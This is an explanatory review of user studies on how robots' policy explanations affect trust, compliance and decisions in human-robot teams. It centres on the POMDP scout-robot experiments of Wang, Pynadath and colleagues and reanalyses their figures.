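# User studies of policy explanations in human-robot teams

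## What a robot's explanation is and how its effects are measured

A policy explanation is any message or display that shows a person how a robot or software agent chooses its actions, or why it took a particular one. The policy is the rule that sets an action for each situation. Researchers design these explanations for people who share a task with a robot, and test them in user studies where some volunteers receive the explanation and others work without it. They compare how well the teams did, how much people trusted the robot, and whether people could predict its actions. Most of these teams existed only in simulation, and most of the founding experiments date from 2016 to 2024.

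*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) contains a typical exchange between a scout robot and a human teammate who are searching a town for threats. The robot scans a cafe and reports, "I think the place is dangerous. I am 78% confident about this assessment." The teammate must then choose between losing time putting on protective gear and going in without it.

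A teammate who asks why the robot called this cafe dangerous is asking about a single decision, and the 78% figure is a partial answer. Asking when the robot calls any building dangerous is a question about the whole policy, and a good answer has to cover buildings the pair have not reached yet. If the teammate puts on the gear and finds the cafe empty, the explanation has to identify the cause of the failure, such as a bad sensor. If the robot refuses an order to enter the cafe, the teammate has to learn what is preventing it before giving a better order.

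*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers on agents that learn from rewards by whether each method explains the policy, a sequence of actions, or one action. Other surveys call an explanation of one action local and an explanation of the policy global. This scheme has no separate category for failures and refusals, although that is when a teammate most needs to know what to do next.

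Research has concentrated on why-questions about single decisions, but people may care more about other questions. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would ask the robot. The largest category, at 21.4%, concerned details of how the robot carried out the task. Participants gave the highest importance ratings to questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical situations and how it makes sure that it acts correctly. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating. A language model can now give a fluent answer to any of these questions, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it may make the answer up if it lacks the robot's logs and decision data.

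### Policies, MDPs and beliefs

The standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent, the probabilities that an action will lead from one state to another, and a reward that scores each outcome. A policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. The best policy yields the most reward over the long run, so it may involve a loss now for a gain later.

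An MDP agent knows which state it is in. A robot with imperfect sensors does not, and the model for that case is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has six parts, ⟨S, A, P, Ω, O, R⟩, which in the scout robot's task are as follows:

- S, the states: where the robot and its teammate are, the teammate's health, the time used so far, and which buildings hold a threat.
- A, the actions: moving to a location, and declaring a building safe or dangerous.
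- P, the transition probabilities: how likely each action is to lead to each new state, for example to an injury after a wrong "safe".
- Ω, the observations: the readings that the sensors can return.
- O, the observation function: how likely each reading is in each true state, including misses and false alarms.
- R, the reward: positive for searched buildings and a healthy teammate, negative for lost time.

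Since the true state is hidden, the robot works from a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, sets out the update that follows each action *a* and observation *ω*:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, ω) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(ω | b, a)

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief, the factor O weights that prediction by how likely the sensor reading is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, with invented numbers, the robot starts with a 50% belief that gunmen are in the cafe. Its camera misses gunmen 30% of the time when they are present and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when they are absent. The camera detects no gunmen. The probability that gunmen are present and the camera misses them is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the probability that they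 are absent and the camera raises no alarm is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The belief in gunmen therefore falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%.

The robot then uses the reward to choose its recommendation. If putting on the gear takes one minute and an injury forces a ten-minute restart, going in unprotected loses an average of 2.5 minutes. The robot should therefore declare the cafe dangerous, even though it puts the chance of safety at 75%. A teammate who hears only "dangerous" cannot tell whether the camera picked something up or the robot gave great weight to a modest risk. An observation explanation adds the sensor readings to the recommendation and would show that the camera picked up nothing. A confidence explanation adds the robot's probability of being right, which here is 25%. Wang and colleagues wrote message templates for all six parts of the model.

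In a POMDP, the policy maps beliefs, rather than states, to actions. With *n* states, the possible beliefs fill a continuous space of *n* − 1 dimensions, so no table can list the whole policy. Many robots never compute all of it. They use what Kurniawati calls an online solver to find a good action for the current belief, take that action, and repeat the process. Any explanation of such a policy as a whole therefore selects from it or simplifies it.

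### Performance, trust and compliance

Team performance is an objective result of the joint task. Wang and colleagues measured the share of missions that succeeded and the share of correct decisions, where a correct decision means wearing the gear when there is a threat and not wearing it when there is none. These measures can differ, because a teammate who wears the gear everywhere survives every building without listening to the robot but decides wrongly at every safe one. Other tasks are measured by completion time. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) told players to finish a house in the video game Minecraft as quickly as possible with the help of a software agent.

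Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. A person can trust a machine but not use it because switching it on takes too long, so trust ratings and reliance can differ even when both are measured correctly. Studies usually measure trust by asking people to rate statements on a scale, often from 1 to 7. They measure reliance from task logs, commonly as compliance, the share of the robot's recommendations that the person follows.

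Explanations should help people trust a robot as much as its abilities warrant, rather than simply trust it more. Lee and See call this match between a person's trust and what the machine can do calibration. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little can lead to disuse, in which people reject help that would have served them. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) applies this idea to explanations and distinguishes global calibration, where trust matches the robot's overall record, from local calibration, where trust matches its ability in a particular setting. The paper's example is a partly self-driving vehicle that performs well on highways and worse in cities. A driver whose trust matches the vehicle's average performance would trust it too much in cities.

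Compliance alone cannot reveal this kind of error. For example, Ana and Ben might each receive 100 recommendations from a robot that is right 80 times. Every choice has two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation means choosing correctly. Ana follows the robot the 80 times it is right and overrules it the 20 times it is wrong. Ben also follows it 80 times, but his refusals are unrelated to its mistakes.

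| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed (of 80) | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 0 | 16 |
| Compliance | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 100 | 68 |

Ben would have done better to obey the robot every time, which would have given him 80 correct decisions. Yet his compliance rate exactly equals the robot's reliability, so he could meet a criterion that has been used for good calibration. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes work by Wang and Pynadath that counted trust as appropriate when both the trust ratings and the compliance rate matched the robot's reliability.

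The remedy is to count the robot's right and wrong recommendations separately. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and Ben does it in 16 of 20 cases. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and he does that in 16 of 80. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, of which 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance. These counts don't show whether the advice helped, because Ana might have known the right answer every time without the robot. To find out, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide once before the advice and again after it. The scout robot's teammate decides only after hearing the report, so researchers cannot use the mission logs to distinguish good use of advice from good independent judgement.

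Many studies do not count errors by type. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), much research still measures trust with one overall self-report, although calibration is how well a person's trust matches the system's capability, and this match changes as people gain experience.

### Understanding and situation awareness

Studies measure self-reported understanding by asking people to rate statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process", which Wang and colleagues used. They listed this item among their study's limits because a high rating does not show that the person understood anything. Studies test understanding with questions that have right answers, such as what the robot will do next, what it would do if one input changed, or which sensor is broken. People who feel well informed can still answer these questions incorrectly.

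Many of these tests build on situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is happening, level 2 is comprehending what it means, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. The usual objective test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the task without warning, blanks the display and asks factual questions about the moment just before the freeze.

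Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, a study in which 30 people walked through a cluttered room while a real robot dog searched for places that needed their attention. Half saw the robot's position and planned path through augmented-reality glasses, which overlay graphics on the real room, and half saw the same information on a phone. At three points the researchers stopped the robot, whited out the headset display and asked six questions, three about the robot and three about the surroundings. They asked, for example, whether the robot was in the other half of the room (level 1), who was closer to the next task location (level 2) and which region the robot would go to next (level 3). At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The glasses did not reliably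 improve answers at levels 2 and 3. A single combined score would have obscured this difference between levels, which matters here because predicting a robot is a level 3 skill.

Paleja and colleagues adapted the questions to policies. Their level 2 items covered the agent's capabilities and the features its policy uses, and their level 3 items included the input needed to produce a favourable action. Each question had two to four possible answers, so a person who guessed would get between a quarter and a half of them right, and scores are hard to interpret without that baseline.

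The freezes also distract people and can harm the performance that a study is trying to measure. A rating scale avoids these interruptions. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes the most popular one, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people answer ten questions after the task. The score is U − (D − S), where U is understanding of the situation, D is the demand on attention, and S is the supply of attention. As with every self-report, people cannot lower their ratings to account for a hazard they never noticed.

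### Comparing groups and giving people a stake

In a between-subject design, each participant encounters only one version of the robot. Wang and colleagues built eight versions by combining two levels of ability with four kinds of message, and assigned 25 or 30 people to each. This design prevents a participant's reaction to one message from affecting their reaction to another, but differences between people add noise, and small groups may hide a real effect.

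In a within-subject design, every participant sees all the versions, so each person's responses can be compared across them. In the first of their two experiments, Paleja and colleagues showed 48 people the same agent with no explanation, with a short status message and with a diagram of its policy. This design risks carry-over, because someone who has studied the diagram still remembers it when they later see the agent without an explanation. The researchers randomised the order, which spreads this effect over the conditions but does not remove it from any one person's answers.

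The participant's role matters as much as the grouping, because people who only watch can study an explanation at leisure, while people working with the agent have to read it as they work. In that first experiment, participants watched recorded play and answered SAGAT questions. In the second, they built the house alongside the agent. Using separate experiments kept interruptions out of the joint task, but it also means the understanding scores and building times cannot establish that the people who understood the agent best also worked with it best.

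Advising a robot, such as telling a stuck robot which part to check, falls between watching it and depending on it. The adviser needs to understand the robot accurately, because wrong advice leads to a wasted repair, but may lose nothing personally. Someone who depends on a robot cannot reach their own goal unless it does its part. Verhagen et al., in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, rank such relationships from complete independence to required interdependence, in which neither partner can carry out the action alone.

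Under Lee and See's definition, trust arises only when a person depends on the machine for something. A trust rating from someone who has only watched a video is closer to a prediction of trust. Simulated missions create only mild dependence. If a robot scout wrongly reports "safe" and its human teammate believes it, the teammate dies on screen and has to restart the search.

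## A scout robot explains advice computed from a POMDP

Wang and colleagues presented the scout robot in 2016 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, reported on the same robot that year at HRI, a conference on human-robot interaction. The researchers wanted to know whether software could turn a robot's decision model into messages that help a person judge when to follow the robot's advice. In earlier trust experiments, researchers had written the explanations by hand. Software could already generate explanations for rule-based programs such as expert systems and, more recently, for MDPs, but not for POMDPs.

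The participant and the robot search a simulated foreign town in a web browser. Each participant plays three missions of eight buildings each, which makes 24 decisions if they never have to start again. The robot enters each building first, carrying a detector for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can spot gunmen, and a microphone that picks up conversations. It then declares the building safe or dangerous. The participant enters with or without protective gear and learns whether the robot was right. Putting the gear on and taking it off each take about 30 seconds, so wearing it in every building would add eight minutes to a mission with limited time. A participant who enters a dangerous building without it has to search the whole town again.

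*Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2015) gives the reasons for this set-up. In several earlier simulations a person supervised the robot, but the researchers made theirs an independent teammate so that people could rely on it too much or too little. They gave its mistakes serious consequences because people will go along with even an incompetent robot when little is at stake. They also left out both a map marking buildings red or green and a display of raw sensor readings, so participants learned about a building only from the robot's messages.

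Because of that last choice, participants who received an explanation often received data that other participants never saw. A plain panel of sensor readings might have helped as much as the robot's sentences, but neither 2016 paper compares the two.

### Six message templates

The robot runs on PsychSim, a program for simulating agents that pursue goals and model the people around them. At each building, the program simulates a limited number of steps ahead and picks the declaration with the highest expected reward. Templates then turn parts of this calculation into English.

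| Part of the POMDP | What the program computes or looks up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A, action | The declaration with the highest expected reward | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| S, state | The belief that the building is safe | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| P, transition probabilities | The chance of injury without gear in each possible state, weighted by the belief in that state | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" |
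| Ω, observation | A stored sentence for each sensor reading | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| O, observation function | How often the model expects the camera to miss gunmen who are present | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| R, reward | The expected effect on the teammate's health and on time, each of which selects a positive or negative sentence | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

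The same templates work for any POMDP, although someone has to write new sentences for each task's actions, readings and goals. Most of the templates explain one decision about one building. The O message is more general, because a camera that misses 30% of gunmen in the cafe will miss 30% of them elsewhere. Later researchers used templates to summarise whole policies.

Every message describes the robot's model of the world, which can be wrong. If the camera breaks and nobody updates the model, the O message will still report the 30% miss rate that the robot uses in its reasoning, even though that rate is no longer correct for the camera.

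### From conflicting sensors to a sentence

The cafe example shows how a confidence explanation can warn of an error. The numbers are again invented. The robot's belief that gunmen are present has fallen from 50% to 25% because the camera detected nobody.

The microphone then picks up a suspicious conversation. Suppose that the model expects this in 60% of buildings with gunmen and 30% of buildings without them, and treats the two sensors' errors as unrelated. The update is:

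- Gunmen present: 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15
- Gunmen absent: 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225
- New belief in gunmen: 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.225) = 40%

The search has just begun, so an injury would mean repeating two minutes of work. Going in unprotected therefore loses 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes on average, less than the one minute the gear takes. The robot declares the cafe safe, and with a confidence explanation its message reads, "I think the place is safe. I am 60% confident about this assessment." If the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation instead, the robot's estimated probability of gunmen would have fallen to 16%, and the message would have stated 84% confidence.

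Suppose the camera is broken and never detects anyone, but the model still uses a 70% detection rate for gunmen. The empty image carries no information, so the belief should have stayed at 50% until the microphone reading, which should then have raised it to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.15), or 67%. At that level, going in unprotected loses 1.33 minutes on average, so the robot should have declared the cafe dangerous instead of safe. The participant's only warning is a confidence of 60% instead of the usual 84%. An observation explanation would warn the participant differently, by mentioning a suspicious conversation in a building that the robot calls safe.

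### Results with a faulty robot and a perfect one

For the AAMAS paper, Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They paid each person $10 for a session of up to 90 minutes and analysed data from 202 of them. Only one was an active service member.

The high-ability robot was always right. The low-ability robot had a broken camera, and its only mistakes were to call some dangerous buildings safe. Wang and colleagues put its error rate at 16.7%, which corresponds to 4 buildings in 24. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed the data in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* and give the low-ability robot's accuracy as 80%. They also report that a script fixed the sequence of sensor readings and recommendations, so differences in outcome between people with the same robot came from their own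 choices.

Both robots came in four versions:

- No explanation: the declaration alone.
- Two sensors: the declaration, the readings of the chemical sensor and the camera, and sentences from the reward template about the danger and the gear.
- Three sensors: the declaration and the readings of the chemical sensor, the camera and the microphone.
- Confidence: the declaration and the probability that it was right.

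No participant received the P or O messages, so the study does not show whether injury probabilities or sensor error rates would have helped. The averages for the low-ability robot were:

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Mission success | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
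| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |

The three-sensor and confidence groups did significantly better than the two-sensor and no-explanation groups on trust, understanding, mission success and correct decisions. The three-sensor and confidence groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the two-sensor group did no better than the group with no explanation. Differences in compliance were too small to be reliable.

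A person who always obeyed this robot would have decided correctly about 83% of the time. People given no explanation or only two sensor readings did worse, so using their own judgement made them less accurate. People given three readings or a confidence figure did better than they would have by always obeying.

The averages also allow an estimate of how people treated right and wrong advice. A decision is correct when a person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. Adding the compliance rate to the rate of correct decisions therefore counts each case of followed right advice twice and each case of wrong advice once. Subtracting the 16.7% of decisions in which the robot was wrong and halving the result gives the share of all decisions in which people followed right advice. For the confidence group, this is (84.6 + 91.9 − 16.7) ÷ 2, or 79.9% of decisions, out of the 83.3% in which the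 robot was right.

| Estimates for the low-ability robot | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people followed | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Wrong advice that people followed | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |

These figures are approximate because people who had to restart made extra decisions and may have received a different mix of right and wrong advice. An error rate of 20% instead of 16.7% would shift the figures by less than four points. They show that the useful explanations reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. This improvement barely changes compliance, because following more of the right advice raises it and following less of the wrong advice lowers it.

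With the high-ability robot, explanations had no significant effect on trust, understanding, correct decisions or mission success. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who never saw the robot fail had no reason to study its messages. Participants overruled this perfect robot in 7% to 12% of decisions. Those who saw confidence figures overruled it most often, although the difference was not significant. Seeing a low confidence figure when the robot correctly reported "safe" may have led some of them to put on gear they did not need.

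Despite this null result, the explanations may have had an effect that the study was too small to detect. Mission success with the perfect robot was 77.4% without an explanation, 91.7% with three sensor readings and 94.7% with a confidence figure. The 17-point gap between the lowest and highest rates would matter in practice, but it was not statistically significant with groups of this size.

### Why two sensor readings failed

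Wang and colleagues first ran a pilot with 121 participants that compared only two kinds of message, the bare declaration and the two-sensor explanation. They published it separately as *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015). People who received the explanation felt they understood the robot better, with an average rating of 5.8 compared with 5.2, but they did not complete more missions or trust the robot's ability more.

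The researchers attributed the failure to the message not helping participants decide whether to wear the gear. An attentive person might enter a few buildings the robot had called safe, meet gunmen the camera had missed, and conclude that the camera was broken. At the next building, the robot again reports that its camera has detected no gunmen. The person now knows this reading is worthless, but still doesn't know whether gunmen are inside. Wearing the gear everywhere would be safe but would use up the limited time.

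In the cafe example, with its invented numbers, someone who disregards the broken camera estimates a 50% chance of gunmen whatever it shows. A microphone reading raises the chance to 67% after a suspicious conversation and lowers it to 36% after a friendly one. If an injury loses two minutes and wearing the gear takes one, the gear is worth wearing when the chance of gunmen is above 50%. Microphone readings therefore change the best decision from one building to the next, but knowing that the camera is broken does not.

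A confidence figure can also help a participant decide when to ignore the robot. When the faulty camera disagreed with the working sensors, the robot's confidence in its wrong declaration fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that a participant could learn a simple rule, such as ignoring any recommendation with a confidence below 75%. The rule would not help anyone repair the robot, because the confidence figure does not show that the camera is at fault.

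Both explanations depended on the fault the researchers chose. One sensor failed, always in the same direction, but another could contradict it and reveal the mistake. If the camera and microphone had failed together, three readings would have agreed on a wrong answer and the robot's confidence would have stayed high.

### Testing the inference

The researchers concluded that explanations improve teamwork when they help a person decide what to do. They formed this idea after the first round failed, then wrote two new messages to fit it, so the second round could have produced evidence against it. However, they recruited the people who saw the new messages later than the people who saw no explanation. Random assignment made the groups comparable within each round but not across rounds, and the comparison between no explanation and a useful one uses groups from different rounds.

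The perfect robot's advice contained no errors that an explanation could have helped people spot, yet mission success with it was still 14 and 17 points higher in the two second-round groups than in the first-round group without an explanation. Some of the gain with the faulty robot may therefore be due to the later recruits or some other difference between the rounds. The mission counts are another reason for doubt. In the 2015 pilot by Wang and colleagues, an average of 2.6 out of 3 missions with the perfect robot succeeded, or about 87%, well above the 77.4% reported in the HRI paper for the group without explanations.

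The rate of correct decisions is better evidence of the explanations' effect. With the perfect robot, the second-round groups decided correctly 93.0% and 87.8% of the time, no better than the 93.4% of the first-round group without an explanation. With the faulty robot, the second-round groups were at least 13 percentage points ahead of both first-round groups. If the later recruits had a general advantage, it should have appeared with both robots, so the explanations probably account for most of this gain.

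Between rounds, Wang and colleagues added the microphone and also removed the sentences about wearing gear, which they considered redundant. Comparing the three-sensor explanation with the two-sensor one therefore cannot separate the benefit of the extra reading from the benefit of a less repetitive message. Brevity alone is unlikely to be the cause, because people who read the shortest message, the bare declaration, did badly. A cleaner test would divide people among all the messages in the same round, keep the wording constant, and include a third sensor whose readings are unrelated to the danger.

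Missing data could also have made the explanations look more effective than they were. The researchers excluded 18 people who skipped survey questions or left the simulation, and all 18 had been receiving explanations. If they left because they were failing, the remaining participants would look more successful than the full group. *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) gives the final group sizes for the faulty robot, so the worst case can be calculated. Of the 25 people assigned to each new message, 21 remained in the three-sensor group and 23 in the group given confidence figures. If everyone missing had failed every mission, success would drop from 93.7% to 79% in the first group and from 97.0% to 89% in the second. Both rates are still far above the 52.2% success rate without an explanation.

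#### Ratings of trust and understanding

The ratings are harder to interpret than the decisions. People rated their understanding of the perfect robot at 5.82 and of the faulty robot at 3.66 when neither robot explained anything. Neither group had learned anything about how the robot reasoned, so the rating seems to reflect how well things went. Wang and colleagues were concerned that confidence figures raised the rating without revealing any of the robot's inner workings. *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) reports a study with the same simulation, in which confidence explanations again improved decisions but fewer people could name the faulty parts.

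Trust ratings have a similar problem. Gurney and colleagues compared people who had worked with the same version of the robot and followed its advice equally often. Those who had made more correct choices rated it higher on benevolence, a scale with items such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare," although it had behaved identically towards everyone. Each additional correct choice out of 24 was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher. The researchers could not establish the same pattern for trust in the robot's ability, because only 78 people had answered every item on that scale. The trust averages in the 2016 papers cover far more people, so they must include incomplete answers or use a shorter list of items.

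The 2017 reanalysis of the faulty-robot data supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that trust after a mission correlated more strongly with the number of correct decisions than with compliance. The correlation with correct decisions rose from 0.26 after the first mission to 0.54 after the third, while the correlation with compliance never exceeded 0.28. The people who reported the most trust had ignored the robot's mistake and then followed its next, correct recommendation.

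This may explain why people who received confidence figures trusted the faulty robot (6.15) almost as much as the perfect one (6.18). They rejected most of the faulty robot's wrong advice, so they may have been rating how useful it was to someone who knew when to doubt it, which would be reasonable. But the robot was wrong one time in six, and their high trust could also mean that they overestimated its reliability. The questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations.

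#### One dataset in two papers

The HRI and AAMAS papers count as one piece of evidence because they describe overlapping data from one project. Both report that three sensor readings and confidence figures helped people with the faulty robot. Their averages for that robot are the same, except that mission success is 97.1% in the HRI paper and 97.0% in the AAMAS paper. The numbers of participants match too. Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people for the HRI analysis, which is the AAMAS total of 220 without the 60 places in the two-sensor conditions. They report analysing 140, although the group sizes they list add up to 142.

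### Later work on explanations that guide decisions

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person check the advice, which is close to the 2016 conclusion. If an AI system says that a maze has a route to the exit, for example, a person would have to solve the maze to check the claim, but could quickly check a highlighted route. Their paper lists 29 results from studies of AI advice and looks for teams that outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. The explanation allowed a check in five cases, and the team outperformed both in all five. In 21 cases it allowed no check and the team did not outperform both. In the other three the team did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

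An explanation that gives three sensor readings fits this rule, because a participant can compare the robot's "safe" with what the microphone picked up. A confidence figure fits less well, because it helps people decide when to be suspicious but gives them nothing to check. Fok and Weld treat confidence scores as the baseline that an explanation has to beat. The three-sensor explanation did not beat it, since its readers decided correctly 87.0% of the time, compared with 91.9% for readers of confidence figures.

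More recent experiments suggest that the value of a confidence figure depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people advice from AI systems that were right on six problems out of ten. In one experiment, 100 people had to identify the missing panel in visual puzzles. They answered 24.6% correctly on their own and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. Adding probabilities, a written explanation or a heat map of the image made no reliable difference. In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its probabilities got about the same, 47.0%. An explanation written by a language model raised the score to 72.5%.

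Confidence figures are more useful in the scout's task than in these problems. A participant who doubts the word "safe" has only one alternative, putting on the gear. Someone who doubts an answer to a puzzle still has to find the right one among several options, and a low probability does not show which one it is. A written argument about a logic question gives the reader steps to check, but people who read these arguments still corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

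Cohen and colleagues also found that people can feel better informed without making better decisions, which complicates the 2016 ratings. They showed 27 people the AI's answer to each visual puzzle, then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation appeared.

Participants cannot ask the scout what would have happened under another plan. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, designed a method for answering such questions in search and rescue. The user draws an alternative route, and the software compares it with the robot's policy across all the missing person's possible locations. In one example, the user's route would have earned more reward given the person's actual location, which was known by then. Averaged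 over all possible locations, however, the robot's policy scored 0.731 for finding the person and the user's route scored 0.296. Kraske and colleagues demonstrated the method on two worked cases but did not test it with users.

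## The scout robot with military students, and with a robot that learns

In the 2016 experiments, the people who saw useful explanations joined later than those who saw none. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2018 study, where every participant worked with some robots that explained their advice and some that did not. The 61 participants were students aged 18 to 23 at a US military college who took part for course credit. Only three had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue.

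Each student searched eight towns of 15 buildings, with ten minutes for each town. Putting on the protective gear and taking it off took 20 seconds each, so wearing it in every building would have used up the ten minutes. Anyone who met a threat without the gear lost three minutes. Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, add that every town had four dangerous buildings. The robot's broken camera missed the gunmen in three of them, so the robot wrongly called those buildings safe but was right about the other 12, or 80%.

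The researchers combined three features to make eight robots:

- Explanation: the robot gave only its declaration, or added a confidence explanation.
- Appearance: it looked like a dog or like a machine on wheels.
- Response to mistakes: it said nothing, or admitted each mistake and promised to learn from it.

Every student worked with all eight robots, one in each town, and the researchers varied the order. At the start of each mission, the researchers told the students that this robot was new to them.

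### Lower compliance and better decisions

Confidence explanations made a statistically significant difference to all five of the main measures:

| | No explanation | Confidence explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Tested understanding (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

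In the 2016 study, people who saw the faulty robot's confidence figures complied slightly more than people who saw no explanation. The military students complied less, but decisions improved in both studies. Wang and colleagues interpret the students' 78.9% compliance as good calibration because it is close to the robot's 80% accuracy. Compliance alone cannot show calibration, so the increase in correct decisions is better evidence.

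By the arithmetic used for the 2016 averages, students followed an estimated 86% of the robot's right advice and practically all of its wrong advice when they got no explanation. When they got confidence figures, they followed an estimated 90% of the right advice and 35% of the wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues say the students who got no explanations trusted the robot too much, but these students had no clearly better option. The robot called 14 buildings safe in each town and was wrong about three of them. A student who entered one of the 14 without gear therefore lost an average of 3/14 × 180 seconds, or about 39 seconds, while one who wore the gear lost 40.

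Confidence figures let the students treat these 14 buildings differently. In a town that Pynadath and colleagues describe in detail, the three wrong reports of "safe" each came with 63% confidence, and the correct ones with 96% or 97%. The gear is worth the 40 seconds it takes when the chance of danger is above 40/180, or 22%. A student who treated the figures as accurate probabilities should therefore have overruled any report of "safe" with less than 78% confidence. Students who made no mistakes in this town behaved as if their limit was about 80%.

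Ignoring recommendations with less than about 90% confidence makes sense only when the robot reports "safe". Some students ignored all of them, including the robot's one warning in this town, which had 86% confidence and was correct. They walked into a chemical threat without gear. They seem to have taken moderate confidence as a reason to do the opposite of what the robot recommended, although an 86% chance of danger is a very good reason to wear the gear.

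Pynadath and colleagues sorted the missions by which of four patterns each student's decisions most resembled:

| Closest pattern | Missions without explanation | Missions with confidence figures |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 160 | 10 |
| Decide correctly at every building | 9 | 146 |
| Follow only very confident recommendations | 1 | 58 |
| Never wear the gear | 76 | 34 |

Nobody completed a perfect mission without an explanation, and the researchers attributed the nine near misses to luck. With confidence figures, students completed 108 perfect missions, but the benefit was uneven. Eleven students made no mistakes in any of their four missions with confidence figures, while 14 never had a perfect mission. Three of those 14 never put on the gear. Pynadath and colleagues suspect that the three disliked the real wait for the gear more than the simulated penalty for dying.

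Students improved with practice, and because every student saw every version, the order could have affected the results. In the first town, no one followed every recommendation, and decisions varied widely as people tried things out. Later, a student might have given a robot a low rating for lacking confidence figures that the previous robot had provided. Such comparisons could not have affected ratings after the first mission, when students had seen no earlier robot. Trust after that mission averaged 2.91 without an explanation and 5.00 with one, almost the same gap as in the whole study.

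### Self-reported and tested understanding

After each mission, students rated how well they understood the robot's decisions and named the parts that needed repair. They felt that they understood the robots better when the robots gave confidence figures, but only about 28% of their answers about the parts were right, compared with about 41% when the robots gave no explanation.

The robot's confidence figure combines all its sensor readings into one number. The figure falls when the sensors disagree, whether the camera has missed a gunman or the microphone has raised a false alarm, so it helps a student decide when to overrule the robot but doesn't show which part has failed.

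Wang and colleagues suggest that students without explanations had to work out the robot's weakness. The robot kept missing gunmen but never missed chemicals, which suggests the camera was at fault. Students with confidence figures could choose well without looking for a pattern. This account is plausible, but the researchers did not measure what the students paid attention to. Students with confidence figures also ran into fewer gunmen while unprotected, so they may have had fewer memorable clues.

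Two features of the test make the scores harder to interpret. All eight robots had the same fault, so a student who identified it once could repeat the answer for later robots, with or without an explanation. This would have narrowed the gap between the conditions, so the real effect may be larger than the measured one. It is also unclear which answers counted as correct. Wang and colleagues list the audio and video processing units as faulty, whereas Pynadath and colleagues describe the microphone as perfectly accurate. If a right answer had to include the audio unit, some students who correctly blamed the camera may have scored zero. That could have lowered the scores in both conditions, but it does not obviously explain the difference between them.

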